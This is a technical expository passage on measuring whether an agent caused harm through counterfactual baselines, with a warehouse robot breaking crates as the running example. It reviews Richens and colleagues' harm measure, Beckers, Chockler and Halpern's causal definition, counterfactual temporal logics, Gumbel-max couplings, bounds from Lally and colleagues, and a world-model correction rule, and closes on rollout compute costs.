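A simulator can rarely determine the baseline outcome with certainty. It may give a 0.8 probability that the crate would have survived, and turning this into a true-or-false label requires a threshold. Any threshold distorts totals. Suppose a hundred crates broke, and each had a 0.4 chance of surviving under the baseline. The robot probably caused about 40 of the breakages, but a threshold of 0.5 labels none of them. If each chance were 0.6, the same threshold would label all hundred. It is better to store the probability next to the label, add up probabilities to count damage, and apply a threshold only where a formula needs a true-or-false input. The threshold can be low if the label triggers an inspection but needs to be high if it assigns blame.

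The measure of harm that Richens and colleagues propose keeps the probability and adds severity. Let a be the action, x the circumstances that the agent could not influence, y the outcome, and ā the default action, which serves as the baseline. U is the utility of the person affected, a number for how well off she is. The harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y′ | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

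The sum runs over every outcome y′ that the default action could have produced. P(y′ | a, x, y) is the probability that the default would have produced y′, given what actually happened. The maximum removes the cases in which the default would have left the person no better off. Swapping the two utilities inside the maximum gives the benefit.

If a whole crate has utility 1 and a broken one 0, the harm in a run where the crate broke is the probability that it would otherwise have stayed whole. So for a single yes-or-no event, the harm is the probability that the label is true, which causal researchers call the probability of necessity. The formula gives more information than the label when outcomes come in degrees. If the robot smashes a crate that the forklift would only have dented, and a dented crate has utility 0.7, the harm is 0.7.

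This differs from the average effect, which is the difference in expected outcome between the action and the baseline. Suppose half the crates are loose, and the forklift will shake them down if the robot stands still. If the robot takes the aisle, it wedges the loose crates back into place and knocks down the others. Half the crates break either way, so the average effect is 0. But the robot breaks the crates that would have survived without it and saves the ones that would have broken, so it causes harm in half the runs and a benefit in the other half.

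Richens and colleagues prove that the average effect equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. For any two utilities u and v, max{0, u − v} − max{0, v − u} = u − v, and averaging over outcomes gives the result. An experiment that measures only the average effect therefore determines the difference between benefit and harm, but not the size of either. With the warehouse's rates of 20% and 30%, the robot could cause breakages in 10% of runs and prevent none, or cause them in 30% and prevent them in 20%.

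The same is true of the two drug treatments with equal survival rates. The 10% harm of the more dangerous one depends on the causal model's assumption that half of patients would recover unaided, a fifth are allergic to the drug, and the two traits are independent. If the allergy occurred only in patients who would have died without treatment, the trial results would be identical and the harm would be zero.

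Penalising risk does not solve the problem either. In another of Richens and colleagues' examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises the average return multiplies by 20, which turns a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. An assistant that also subtracts a penalty for variance never takes the $10, whatever the size of the penalty. If the penalty is large enough, it cancels the investment, because the variance includes market swings that would have happened without the assistant. A third assistant subtracts λ times the harm from the average return, measuring harm against leaving the investment alone. It takes the $10 when λ is above about 12, and multiplies by 20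 when λ is lower.

### The drug-dose study

Richens and colleagues also applied the formula to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. They used a statistical model, fitted to pooled data from randomised trials, that predicts how much a daily dose reduces the severity of a patient's symptoms. They took this reduction as the utility and a dose of zero as the default. Harm therefore means that a patient's symptoms are worse than they would have been without the drug, and side effects are not counted.

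The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, which weights harm heavily, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the curve, raising the dose relieves symptoms only slightly more but sharply increases the expected harm. Reducing the dose enough to lower the average effect by 0.2% halved the harm, and lowering the effect by 2% cut the harm by 90%.

These figures come from the model, and nobody observed a harmed patient. In the model, a patient's result is the average for her dose plus a personal random score multiplied by the spread of results at that dose, and her score is the same at every dose. If the spread were also the same at every dose, a drug that helped on average would harm no one, so all of the calculated harm comes from the spread growing with the dose. A trial can estimate the averages and the spreads, but it can't show that patients keep their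 scores, because no patient takes two different doses at the same time. The study shows that a maker who accepts such a model can avoid most of the modelled harm while giving up little, which the average effect alone would not reveal.

### When the crate would have broken anyway

Both the label and the formula rest on the rule that an agent caused an event if the event would not have happened otherwise. The best-known problem with this rule is preemption. Suppose the robot knocks the crate down at step 12, and a second robot, one step behind on the same route, would otherwise have knocked it down at step 13. The label is true with a horizon of one step and false with any longer horizon, but most people would say that the first robot broke the crate. The same problem arises in the southern warehouse, where the forklift always brings the crate down.

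Richens and colleagues discuss a case in which Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, and Eve would otherwise have robbed him a moment later. To handle this case, they measure harm only along chosen causal paths. Alice's theft affects Bob directly, and also indirectly by leaving Eve nothing to steal. To find the direct harm, they remove Alice's theft but keep Eve's conduct as it actually was, so she steals nothing. Bob keeps his clubs in this comparison, so Alice harmed him.

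A rival account from Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, reaches the same verdict through a general definition of cause. Their definition is contrastive, meaning that it concerns one action rather than another causing one outcome rather than another. Taking the aisle rather than standing still caused the crate to be broken rather than whole if three conditions hold:

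1. The robot did take the aisle and the crate did break.
2. If the robot had stood still, with some other facts held as they actually were, the crate would have stayed whole. The set of facts held can be empty, which gives the plain rule.
3. No smaller part of the supposed cause would satisfy the second condition.

In their example, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a cannonball that would have killed him hits his body a millisecond later. They include a variable for whether the cannonball killed him, hold it at its actual value of "no", and remove the heart attack. Batman then lives, so the heart attack caused his death. To treat the crate the same way, the simulator needs a variable for whether the second robot hit the crate and a way to hold it at "no" during the baseline rollout. In a hand-built simulator, the maker can switch off contact between the second robot and the crate. A learned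 model that only predicts the next camera image may have no way to do this.

Overdetermination looks similar but gives a different result. Suppose two robots hit the shelf at the same moment, and either hit alone would have brought the crate down. Without the first robot's hit, the crate still falls, even if the second robot's actions are held fixed, because the second robot also hit the shelf. By Beckers and colleagues' definition, neither hit is a cause on its own, but the pair is, since the crate survives if both are absent. Each hit is therefore part of a cause. Richens and colleagues' measure also gives zero harm for each robot separately, even along the direct path, and a positive harm if the default is that both robots stand still. The labelling function therefore needs the group baseline from the previous section, and should attach the label to the group.

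### Breaking one crate to save ten

Suppose a rack is tipping over and will break ten crates. The robot shoves an eleventh crate underneath, which props up the rack but crushes the crate. With one label for each crate, caused_breakage is true for the eleventh and false for the others. If the maker instead counts the owner's intact crates, she has ten rather than one, so the harm is zero and the benefit is nine. But the formula concerns one person's utility, so if the eleventh crate belonged to a different customer, that customer suffered the full harm.

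Richens and colleagues argue that cases like this have no single answer, and compare two stories. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which happens to stop Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Both stories have the same causal model, with the same three levels of outcome for Bob, yet most people think the thief harmed Bob and the shooter did not. Richens and colleagues use the direct harm for the theft, which is 1, and the total harm for the shooting, which is 0. In the warehouse, the direct harm is one crate and the total harm is zero.

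Beckers and colleagues handle the problem by defining two degrees of harm and comparing the actual outcome with a default level of well-being, the default utility. An action harms someone if the outcome is below the default utility and taking the action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. It strictly harms the person if, in addition, the alternative would not have led to a worse outcome.

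They apply this to a self-driving car that meets a stationary car on a motorway. The car steers into the safety fence and mildly injures its passenger, Bob, who would have been hurt worse in a collision. If the default is that Bob is unhurt, the car harmed him, because he would have been unhurt if the car had not steered into the fence and the collision had still not occurred. It did not strictly harm him compared with doing nothing, which would have led to the collision. Bob objects that the car could have alerted him and that he would then have steered clear. If he is right, and the model includes this option, the car did strictly harm him. By the same reasoning, the robot harmed the owner of the eleven crates but did not strictly harm her.

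The default utility also separates harm from failing to help. Beckers and colleagues give the example of Batman not tipping a waiter. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the default is the utility of getting a tip, so Batman harms the waiter. He does not harm the waiter in a place where nobody expects a tip, even though the causal structure is the same. Richens and colleagues reach the same two verdicts by changing the default action. A warehouse could set the default utility to reflect a contract. If a customer has agreed to accept two broken crates in every hundred, the first two breakages do not put her below the default.

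### Where the accounts disagree

Beckers and colleagues object that a measure based on a default action gives zero harm whenever the agent takes that action. Richens and colleagues respond by picking another default, as they do for the doctor who follows the guidelines. The objection about paths is harder to answer. Beckers and colleagues point out that choosing which causal paths to count gives the modeller another way to tailor the result, and that nothing explains how to choose. The theft and the shooting, for example, have identical causal models, so the reason for treating them differently has to come from outside the model.

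Holding facts fixed has its own bad consequences, as Richens and colleagues show with an example. A soldier is drowning, and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the soldier is shot dead. He would have died whatever the officer did. But on Beckers and colleagues' definition the officer harmed him, because a rescue attempt would have saved him if we hold fixed that the first sniper did not shoot. The harm is even strict, because a rescue attempt would in fact have led to an equally bad outcome rather than a worse one.

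The two accounts also differ about damage that someone later makes up for. If Alice steals money from Bob and Eve then gives him the same amount, he ends up with what he had before. With that as the default, Alice did not harm him by Beckers and colleagues' definition. The definition would count the theft as harm only if the default were more money than he ever had. In Richens and colleagues' measure, the direct harm is the full amount stolen. Similarly, if the robot breaks a crate and the manager replaces it from spare stock, a label for the breakage is true although the customer has lost nothing.

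The definitions also differ in how much computation they need. The plain rule needs one baseline rollout for each setting of the chance factors. Beckers and colleagues' definition may require a search through every set of facts that could be held fixed, and ten such facts give 1,024 sets. They accept that the problem is intractable in general but expect real cases to involve few variables. Richens and colleagues doubt this, since even their drug model has continuous doses and outcomes.

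For event labels, the plain rule with a stated horizon is the better starting point because it takes little compute and its result is easy to check against the rollout. Where several agents share a space, the maker can add a second label for direct breakage, which keeps the other agents' actions as they were. When the two labels disagree, the run contains preemption or a trade of one loss for another, and a person should review it. Neither label will flag the breakage when two robots hit the shelf together, so the group baseline is still necessary.

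### Writing the label as a formula

The choices of baseline, horizon and threshold can all appear in one formula. Kazemi and Paoletti call their logic PCFTL, for Probabilistic CounterFactual Temporal Logic. Its central operator, I@t.P≥p(φ), is true if the requirement φ would have held with probability at least p, had the change I taken effect t steps ago and stayed in force. Let I replace the robot's policy with standing still. At step 12 of the run, the label is

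caused_breakage = broken ∧ I@12.P≥0.9(G[0,12] ¬broken)

In words, the crate is broken, and if the robot had stood still for the last twelve steps, the crate would have stayed whole throughout with probability at least 0.9. The numbers in brackets after G are steps counted from the moment of the change. Replacing 12 with 1 in both places gives the stepwise inaction baseline.

The upper bound on G is the horizon. If it is 30 instead of 12, the comparison continues for eighteen steps past the end of the observed run. Up to step 12, the procedure uses the chance factors it inferred from the run by Gumbel-max sampling, and after that it draws new ones. Extending the comparison can change the label. If the second robot would have knocked the crate down at step 13, the label is true with a bound of 12 and false with a bound of 30. Kazemi and Paoletti give the example of two policies that look equally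 safe because both avoid an obstacle during the observed period, although one may have left the agent in a much more dangerous position.

Ordinary temporal logics evaluate a requirement on one fixed system. They can express "the crate never breaks" or, in their probabilistic versions, "under this policy the crate breaks with a probability below 0.2", but not what another policy would have done in the run that actually occurred. Probabilistic hyperproperties, which relate several policies, can compare two policies from the present state onwards, but they can't condition on an observed run. PCFTL can also express how much a change alters a probability, and it can express a regret monitor, which checks whether another policy would have met a safety threshold in a run where the current policy missed it.

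Kazemi and Paoletti decide whether a formula holds by simulating alternative runs one at a time until the evidence is strong enough for preset error rates. Their procedure doesn't allow a counterfactual operator inside another temporal formula, so it can't directly check "the robot never causes a breakage", which needs the label at every step. Writing the labels into the trace first avoids this restriction.

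They tested the logic on two sets of grid worlds. In a 4×4 grid, the agent had to reach a goal within ten steps without entering an unsafe region. At each step, it had a 0.1 probability of taking a random action instead of the intended one. They observed runs of a deliberately poor policy and calculated how an optimal policy would have fared in the same circumstances. The optimal policy would have succeeded more often, but the gain was smaller if it took over one step later.

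The other tests used four tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small environments for learning agents, on 6×6 grids with runs of 50 steps. The current policy had trained for 10 million steps and the alternative for only 200. The procedure found that the trained policy met each requirement with a probability of at least 0.9 and that the undertrained one would not have done so. It needed at most 125 simulated runs per verdict, but the policies differed so much that the right answers were obvious. The test needs more runs as the true probability approaches the threshold. All of these worlds had finitely many states and known transition probabilities, unlike a warehouse.

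Finkbeiner and Siber's logic uses no probabilities and evaluates a counterfactual on the traces most similar to the actual one. "If the robot had stayed out of the aisle, the crate would have survived" is true if the crate survives in all of these traces, and the "might" version is true if it survives in at least one. The label's maker describes the change as a condition on the trace and, unlike in PCFTL, doesn't have to supply a complete alternative policy.

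The maker's definition of similarity plays the role that inference about chance plays in PCFTL. If similarity concerns only the robot's actions, a trace in which the forklift shakes the crate down is as close as one in which it does not. For a breakage that happens 20% of the time, the "would" statement is then false and the "might" statement is true. If similarity also covers the forklift's movements and the crate's position, only traces that match on those conditions count as closest.

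Some changes cannot be compared in size, such as moving an elevator up twice at the start of a run or doing so a little later. In such cases, the philosopher David Lewis's classic definition of "would" can make a statement true when it holds for only one of several equally reasonable changes, so Finkbeiner and Siber revised the definition to require that it hold for all of them. For systems that the logic can describe, an algorithm can always decide, without sampling error, whether such a statement is true of a run that ends in a repeating loop. The computation required can grow extremely fast with the complexity of the formula, and they suggest using simpler fragments of the logic in practice. Their approach suits software with a finite, exact model, where "would" has a definite answer, but for a crate and a forklift, a probability is more informative than "might".

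## Holding chance fixed between the two courses

A formula in PCFTL, Kazemi and Paoletti's logic, is about one particular run, so the program that evaluates it has to simulate the baseline under that run's hidden disturbance. In the standard computation, the program infers the hidden disturbance from what happened (abduction), replaces the agent's behavior with the baseline (action), and runs the model forward with the inferred disturbance (prediction).

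We can apply the steps to the crate by treating the whole run as a single time step and combining everything hidden into one number U, which measures how precariously the crate sits and is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose that in the maker's model the crate falls when U is above 0.7 if the robot takes the short aisle, and when U is above 0.8 if it stands still. These thresholds reproduce the breakage rates of 30% and 20%.

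1. Abduction: the crate broke behind the robot, so U was above 0.7. Nothing else is known, so it could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.
2. Action: the program replaces "take the aisle" with "stand still".
3. Prediction: the crate now falls only if U is above 0.8, which covers two thirds of the remaining range. It survives in the other third, so the probability that the robot caused the breakage is 1/3.

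Once U has a value, nothing in this model is random. The label is still a probability because many values of U fit the same trace. A more detailed trace rules some of them out. If the crate fell at the lightest touch, U was probably near 1 and the forklift would have broken the crate too.

In more complicated models, a program can do the abduction by rejection sampling, as Kazemi and Paoletti do. It draws a disturbance at random, simulates the actual conduct with it, and keeps the draw only if the simulation reproduces what happened. For the crate it keeps 30% of the draws. Matching a long run all at once would be impractical. If each of 12 steps had a probability of 0.5, only one draw in 4,096 would match. But each step in their model has its own independent disturbance, so the program can match one step at a time, which takes about 24 draws in all. However, a hidden factor that lasts, such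 as a crate that is loose all night, has to be part of the recorded state, or the model will treat its effect as independent chance at every step.

A program that computes what would have happened under a baseline must return what actually happened when the baseline is the same as what the agent did. A plain rollout fails this check because it uses fresh randomness. If the agent took the aisle and the crate broke, rerunning "take the aisle" will still show the crate surviving 70% of the time.

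### One breakage, three answers

The figure of 1/3 came from using the same U, with the same direction, for both the robot and the forklift. Other models with the same breakage rates give other figures. Let p be the share of all runs in which the crate would break either way. Since it breaks behind the robot in 30% of runs, the probability that the robot caused a given breakage is

1 − p / 0.3

The breakage rates limit p but do not determine it. It can't exceed 0.2, because the crate breaks under inaction in only 20% of runs. It can be as low as 0, because 30% and 20% add up to less than 100%, so the two groups of runs in which the crate breaks need not overlap.

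If the same disturbances break the crate in both cases as often as possible, the chance p that it breaks in both is 0.2, and the probability that the robot caused a given breakage is 1 − 0.2/0.3 = 1/3. If the baseline is drawn independently, as in a plain rollout, p is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and the probability is 0.8. If no disturbance breaks the crate in both cases, p is 0 and the robot caused every breakage. Mixtures of these cases give every value in between, so without assumptions about the overlap, the probability can be anywhere from 1/3 to 1.

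| Out of 100 runs | Breaks either way | Breaks only with the robot | Breaks only without the robot | Never breaks | Probability that the robot caused a breakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest overlap | 20 | 10 | 0 | 70 | 1/3 |
| Independent | 6 | 24 | 14 | 56 | 0.8 |
| No overlap | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 1 |

Each row corresponds to a different physical situation. The overlap is greatest if the robot and the forklift both shake the shelf and the loosest crates fall. The outcomes are independent if the robot breaks crates by clipping them with its arm, regardless of how loose they are. There is no overlap if the robot wedges the loose crates back into place and topples sound ones. With a threshold of 0.5, the label for the broken crate is false in the first situation and true in the other two. Over a hundred runs, 10, 24 and 30 breakages are attributed to the robot in the three situations,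 respectively.

The coupling is the rule that pairs each actual outcome with a baseline outcome under the same disturbance. A maker who compares plain rollouts with the trace has chosen the independent coupling, perhaps without noticing. That choice is hard to defend for crates, since a crate's looseness should affect the outcome both when a robot passes and when a forklift does.

### Why more data does not settle it

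All three rows of the table will still fit the data no matter how many runs a warehouse records, because each run shows what happens to the crate under only one course of action.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026), a paper on robots and vehicles that meet hidden disturbances, illustrates this with two mechanisms much like the U and −U of *WhatIf*. U is again equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the outcome of the actual action is U. The outcome of the alternative action is U in the first mechanism and 1 − U in the second. Tests of one action at a time give the same results for both mechanisms. But if the actual outcome was 0.9, the alternative would have given 0.9 under the first mechanism and 0.1 under the second.

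The crate's two extreme answers come from this difference. With the robot, the crate breaks when U is above 0.7. If the forklift's effect depends on U, the crate breaks without the robot when U is above 0.8, so the robot caused 1/3 of the breakages. If it depends on 1 − U, the crate breaks without the robot when U is below 0.2. Then no value of U breaks the crate both with and without the robot, so the robot caused every breakage.

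A better predictor doesn't help either. A generative world model produces outcomes by transforming random noise, so a program could work back from an outcome to the noise that produced it and reuse that noise under the baseline. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that training on recorded outcomes can't make this reliable. Relabeling the noise for one action only, for instance by replacing u with 1 − u whenever the robot stands still, changes the counterfactuals but leaves every predicted distribution and accuracy score the same. Video models that use the same noise in two branches have this problem too, because they fix a coupling between the branches that may not be the physical one.

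Requiring a model to be consistent with itself does not help identify the true coupling either. *WhatIf* trains its robot-arm model with a "round-trip" penalty, which pushes the disturbance inferred from the actual outcome to match the one inferred from the predicted alternative. Both mechanisms above would pass such a test. Under the second, an outcome of 0.9 implies U = 0.9 and a prediction of 0.1 for the alternative action, and that 0.1 implies U = 0.9 again. *WhatIf* also restricts how an action can affect objects, and any information about the true coupling would have to come from restrictions like these.

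The missing information has to come from knowledge of how the disturbance works. An engineer who builds a simulator by hand supplies it by specifying that a loose crate is loose in both courses. Otherwise, one can assume a coupling, work out the range of answers across all possible couplings, or use a general feature of physical systems that keeps this range small.

### Gumbel-max sampling

The most common assumption for systems with a finite list of states is the Gumbel-max model. Michael Oberst and David Sontag proposed it for counterfactuals in 2019, and Kazemi and Paoletti use it in PCFTL. To choose the next state, the model adds a random number to the logarithm of each candidate's probability and picks the candidate with the highest total. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, a bell curve skewed to the right, which ensures that the model picks each state with exactly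 its assigned probability. These numbers serve as the hidden disturbance, so the program infers them from the actual step and reuses them for the baseline. Researchers also apply the method to language models, where choosing the next word is the same kind of draw.

The crate's two possible outcomes are "broken" and "whole", with random numbers G₁ and G₂ respectively. With the robot in the aisle, the crate breaks if log 0.3 + G₁ is greater than log 0.7 + G₂, which means G₁ − G₂ must be above log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. When the robot stands still, the same difference must be above log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. Any G₁ and G₂ that break the crate when the robot stands still therefore also break it when the robot is in the aisle. This is the coupling with the greatest overlap, so Gumbel-max sampling gives a probability of 1/3 that a crate broken with the robot in the aisle would have stayed whole had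 the robot stood still.

The usual argument for the model is that it has a property called counterfactual stability. Suppose outcome i happened. Then the baseline can lead to a different outcome j only if it makes j relatively more likely, that is, only if

P_baseline(j) / P_actual(j) > P_baseline(i) / P_actual(i)

For a broken crate, the ratio for "whole" is 0.8/0.7, about 1.14, and the ratio for "broken" is 0.2/0.3, about 0.67. The crate may therefore have survived under the baseline, but the condition doesn't determine how probable that is. When a crate stays whole behind the robot, the observed outcome has the higher ratio, so the crate must also stay whole under the baseline. The robot therefore never saves a crate, which rules out every row of the table except the first.

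With two outcomes, counterfactual stability is the assumption that an action that raises the risk of breakage never prevents a breakage. This is reasonable for a robot that only shakes the shelf. Anyone who uses the label to assign responsibility should know that this assumption also gives the robot the least blame consistent with the breakage rates.

The obvious alternative to Gumbel-max sampling lines up the possible states along the interval from 0 to 1, gives each a stretch as long as its probability, draws one random point, and uses the same point for both actions. It does worse because, as Kazemi and Paoletti note, the answers depend heavily on the order of the states, and that order is arbitrary. Suppose the crate ends up whole, dented or broken with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 behind the robot, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 if the robot stands still. If the order is whole, dented, broken,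 a crate that broke would otherwise have been dented in a third of cases. If the order is dented, whole, broken, it would have been whole in a third of cases.

Gumbel-max sampling can also give odd results when there are more than two outcomes. In an example from *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026), a system could move to state 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and it moved to state 1. The counterfactual question is where it would have gone from a different starting point, from which it can reach only state 0, with probability 0.4, or state 2, with probability 0.6. Gumbel-max sampling changes these probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65, although the observation seems to give no reason to change them, since states 0 and 2 were equally likely in the actual step and neither occurred. The change happens because seeing state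 1 win rules out high random numbers for both losers, which leaves less room for chance to make the less likely one win.

### Bounds over all compatible models

Lally and colleagues compute the lowest and highest counterfactual probability allowed by any causal model compatible with a given Markov decision process, so they do not need to choose a coupling. A Markov decision process is a model with a finite list of states in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

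The starting point is an older method that lists every possible type of disturbance. A type specifies the next state for every combination of state and action. For the crate there are four types, which are the four middle columns of the table, and a causal model is any way of dividing the runs among them that gives 30% and 20%. One can then search for the division that makes the robot look best and the one that makes it look worst. The list grows very fast, since a grid with 16 states and 4 actions has 16⁶⁴ types, or about 10⁷⁷. Lally and colleagues prove that in a Markov decision process with no hidden common cause of actions and outcomes, the search always ends in a short formula. With no further assumptions, the probability that the crate would also have broken under the baseline is at most

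min(1, 0.2 / 0.3) = 2/3

and at least

max(0, (0.2 − (1 − 0.3)) / 0.3) = 0

The robot therefore caused the breakage with a probability between 1/3 and 1, as in the table.

Such wide ranges multiply over many steps and become useless, so Lally and colleagues add two assumptions. The first is counterfactual stability, which they impose only for the outcome that occurred. This changes nothing for the crate, because stability would narrow the range only through the runs in which the crate stayed whole. Under the second, counterfactual monotonicity, an outcome that occurred can't be less likely under the baseline than it normally would be, and an outcome that could have occurred but didn't can't be more likely. Since the crate broke, its chance of breaking under the baseline is at least the usual 20%, which lowers the top of the range from 1 to 0.8. The independent redraw therefore assigns the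 robot as much blame as these assumptions allow. The assumptions exclude a robot that wedges loose crates and topples sound ones, so a user who suspects such a robot can drop them and use the wider range.

Lally and colleagues tested the method on two grid worlds, a slippery-ice game, a model of sepsis treatment and an aircraft task. The average width of the ranges was 0.08 in the less random grid world and 0.55 in the more random one. Without the two assumptions, the widths were 0.10 and 0.65, so the assumptions narrow the ranges only slightly. The width depends mainly on how random the system is. The formulas were also 4 to 251 times faster than Gumbel-max sampling, which draws many random numbers for each probability.

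They then looked for the robust policy, the one that would have done best in hindsight under the worst compatible causal model. Averaged over 100 observed runs, its worst-case total reward in the more random grid world was −81, against −230 for the policy that Gumbel-max sampling recommended. In the sepsis model the figures were 1,660 and −85. Some of this advantage is built in, because the robust policy is chosen for its worst case. But the gaps show how much reward someone could lose by relying on Gumbel-max sampling when its coupling is wrong. When they sampled compatible models at random, the Gumbel-max policy sometimes did better on average, for example after a catastrophic run in the sepsis model.

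All this assumes that the maker knows the rates exactly. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, replace each rate with a confidence interval estimated from recorded runs. If the intervals contain the true rates with at least 90% probability, for example, the counterfactual ranges contain the true counterfactual probabilities with at least the same confidence. Their formulas give the narrowest possible range except for one kind of lower bound, where the user can choose between a quick, slightly loose formula and a slow, exact search.

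If the warehouse knows its rates only to within three percentage points, the robot may break as few as 27% of crates and the forklift as many as 23%. The probability that the robot caused the breakage could then be as low as 1 − 0.23/0.27, or about 0.15. It could also be as high as 0.83, so the range widens from 0.33–0.80 to 0.15–0.83. More runs narrow the range towards 0.33–0.80 but no further. Lally and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid world, where they estimated the average reward of a good policy from runs of a poor one. The true average was 333. The range was 249 to 387 with exact rates, 183 to 398 with 10,000 recorded runs, and 241 to 389 with a million.

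Recording another variable can narrow the range of possible values for the probability that the robot caused a breakage, even when more runs can't. Suppose a forklift passes in half of the runs, and the warehouse starts to log which ones. Without the robot, crates break in 40% of the runs with a forklift and never in the others. With the robot, they break in 30% of runs either way. If a crate breaks behind the robot in a run with no forklift, the robot certainly caused it. In a run with a forklift, the rates of 30% and 40% are consistent with any probability from 0 to 1. Averaged over all breakages with the robot, the range is now 0.5 to 1 instead of 1/3 to 1, and the labels are certain for the half that happen without a forklift.

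### Adding the predicted difference to the observed outcome

The methods above need a finite list of states and a probability for every move between them. A robot that works from camera images has neither. For such systems *Counterfactual World Models* proposes a rule that needs only an ordinary world model and the observed outcome:

counterfactual outcome = observed outcome + (prediction for the baseline action − prediction for the actual action)

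Suppose a crate slid 9 cm towards the edge of its shelf as the robot went by. The world model predicts an average slide of 6 cm when the robot passes and 2 cm when it stands still. The rule gives a baseline slide of 9 + 2 − 6 = 5 cm. The 3 cm that the model did not predict must have come from the hidden disturbance, and the rule adds it unchanged to the baseline prediction. If the edge is 8 cm away, the crate fell in the actual run and would have stayed on its shelf under the baseline, so caused_breakage is true.

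The maker has to apply the rule to a physical quantity, such as a position, and then work out the event from the result. Applied directly to the breakage (1 for broken, 0 for whole), the rule would give 1 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. This would mean the robot caused the breakage with a probability of 0.1, which is impossible under any coupling.

The rule is exact if changing the action changes the outcome by the same amount whatever the disturbance. Its mean squared error is the variance of that amount across disturbances, a result that *WhatIf* also derives. To show that the variance is small, *Counterfactual World Models* assumes that the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, like a boat's engine and a current. Over a short time h, the state then changes by

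h × (effect of the action + effect of the disturbance) + terms of order h²

Subtracting the outcome of one action from that of another cancels the effect of the disturbance, except possibly in terms of order h². These terms arise because the action moves the boat to a place where the current is slightly different. The typical error of the rule is therefore at most a constant times h², and the mean squared error at most a constant times h⁴. The disturbance causes outcome variance of order h², so the share the rule leaves unexplained is also of order h². Once the steps are short enough, halving them cuts this share to about a quarter. The paper also proves that no other method given data on only one action per event can improve on this rate in the worst case.

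To test the rule, the researchers trained world models on images from simulators of robots and other physical systems. For each event, they drew a hidden disturbance, such as an offset in a servo motor, then simulated one action for the model to see and three others under the same disturbance to get the true answers. They measured the share of the variance in the true answers that the predictions explained. They had set the disturbances so that a predictor with a perfect model of the simulator but no information about the outcome would explain about half.

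On four simulators (a robotic hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a reaching arm and a container of liquid), the world models alone explained 38–46% of the variance, and the same models with the rule explained 86–96%. Two checks showed that the gain came from the disturbance in the particular event. Copying the observed outcome explained between 7% and 44%, and using the outcome of a different event explained almost nothing. On a fifth simulator, an underwater vehicle, the rule reached 71–74% with the same amount of data and 90–94% with sixteen times as much. More data helps because it improves the model's estimate of the average difference between two actions, but the coupling comes from the physical assumption.

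The best figures depend on converting the image features into physical quantities such as joint angles before applying the rule, and this conversion requires some labelled frames. The rule explained 73–94% on the first four simulators when applied to the features directly. It fails on raw pixels, because adding the difference between two images of a boat leaves a dark imprint and a blurred copy instead of a boat in a new place.

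In another test, a planner had to find the action that would have reached a goal in the event that had just occurred. It succeeded in 35–69% of events with the rule, while a planner that used the true simulator but ignored the outcome succeeded in 14–23%. When labeling a single run, knowing its outcome can help more than having a perfect simulator.

### Where the rule fails

Most of the disturbances in these tests were offsets added to the command, which the rule was designed to handle. The researchers also tried a fault that multiplies the command, like a worn motor that delivers only a fraction of the commanded power. This kind of fault takes more from a large command than from a small one, so the loss in the actual run is the wrong amount for the baseline. For the robotic hand, the rule explained at most 6–11% of the variance, while the same models without it explained 41–42%. With a fault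 halfway between an offset and a multiplier, the rule still explained about 70%.

The other main failure occurs in tasks that involve contact. When a robot pushes a T-shaped block, a small disturbance determines whether the pusher touches the block. Even with exact averages from the simulator, the rule explained between −44% and 6% of the variance in the block's speed, where a negative figure means the predictions were worse than a constant guess. Predictions that ignored the outcome explained 20–39%.

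The rule can give how far the crate would have slid on its shelf, or how far off course the robot would have drifted, but a simulator has to take over when the robot hits the shelf or the crate hits the floor. The researchers also applied the rule to one short transition at a time, without chaining it over long runs. It therefore suits the stepwise inaction baseline better than a baseline in which the robot stands still for twelve steps.

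Recorded runs can reveal some problems with the pairing but can't confirm that it is correct. If outcomes are more spread out under strong commands than under weak ones, the disturbance probably scales the command. If the spread is the same, the pairing may still be wrong, as with U and 1 − U, where the rule's mean squared error is four times that of ignoring the outcome. Recorded runs are also misleading if the choice of action depended on something outside the model's input, as with the robot that mostly stood still on quiet nights.

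One way to measure the coupling is to try two actions while the same disturbance lasts. In the warehouse, an engineer could set a crate loosely on a test shelf, send the robot past, put the crate back in exactly the same position, and let the forklift pass alone. Repeating this with crates at many degrees of looseness would show how often the same crate falls both times. The method works for lasting disturbances, such as a loose crate or a worn motor, but not for a wheel slip that happens once.

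## Training with the labels and the cost of the rollouts

Simulating a baseline takes computing time, and training multiplies it, because an agent may learn from millions of episodes. Suppose a program labels every step of an episode. From each step it simulates the baseline forward, and it repeats this several times because chance differs between rollouts. The number of model steps, meaning single predictions by the world model, is

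steps in the episode × rollouts per step × steps per rollout

If an agent runs 20 rollouts of 50 steps at every step of a 100-step episode, the rollouts take 100 × 20 × 50 = 100,000 model steps, or 1,000 for each step the agent takes. A million such episodes take 10¹¹ model steps. A hand-built simulator that computes a million steps per second would need about 28 hours for them, while a learned model that generates 100 camera images per second would need about 32 years.

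Doubling the length of the rollouts doubles the number of simulated steps. But a longer task usually lengthens both the episode and the rollouts, and if both double, the number of steps quadruples, to 200 × 20 × 100 = 400,000. Doubling the episode's length always has this effect when rollouts run to the end of the episode, since their average length is half the episode's.

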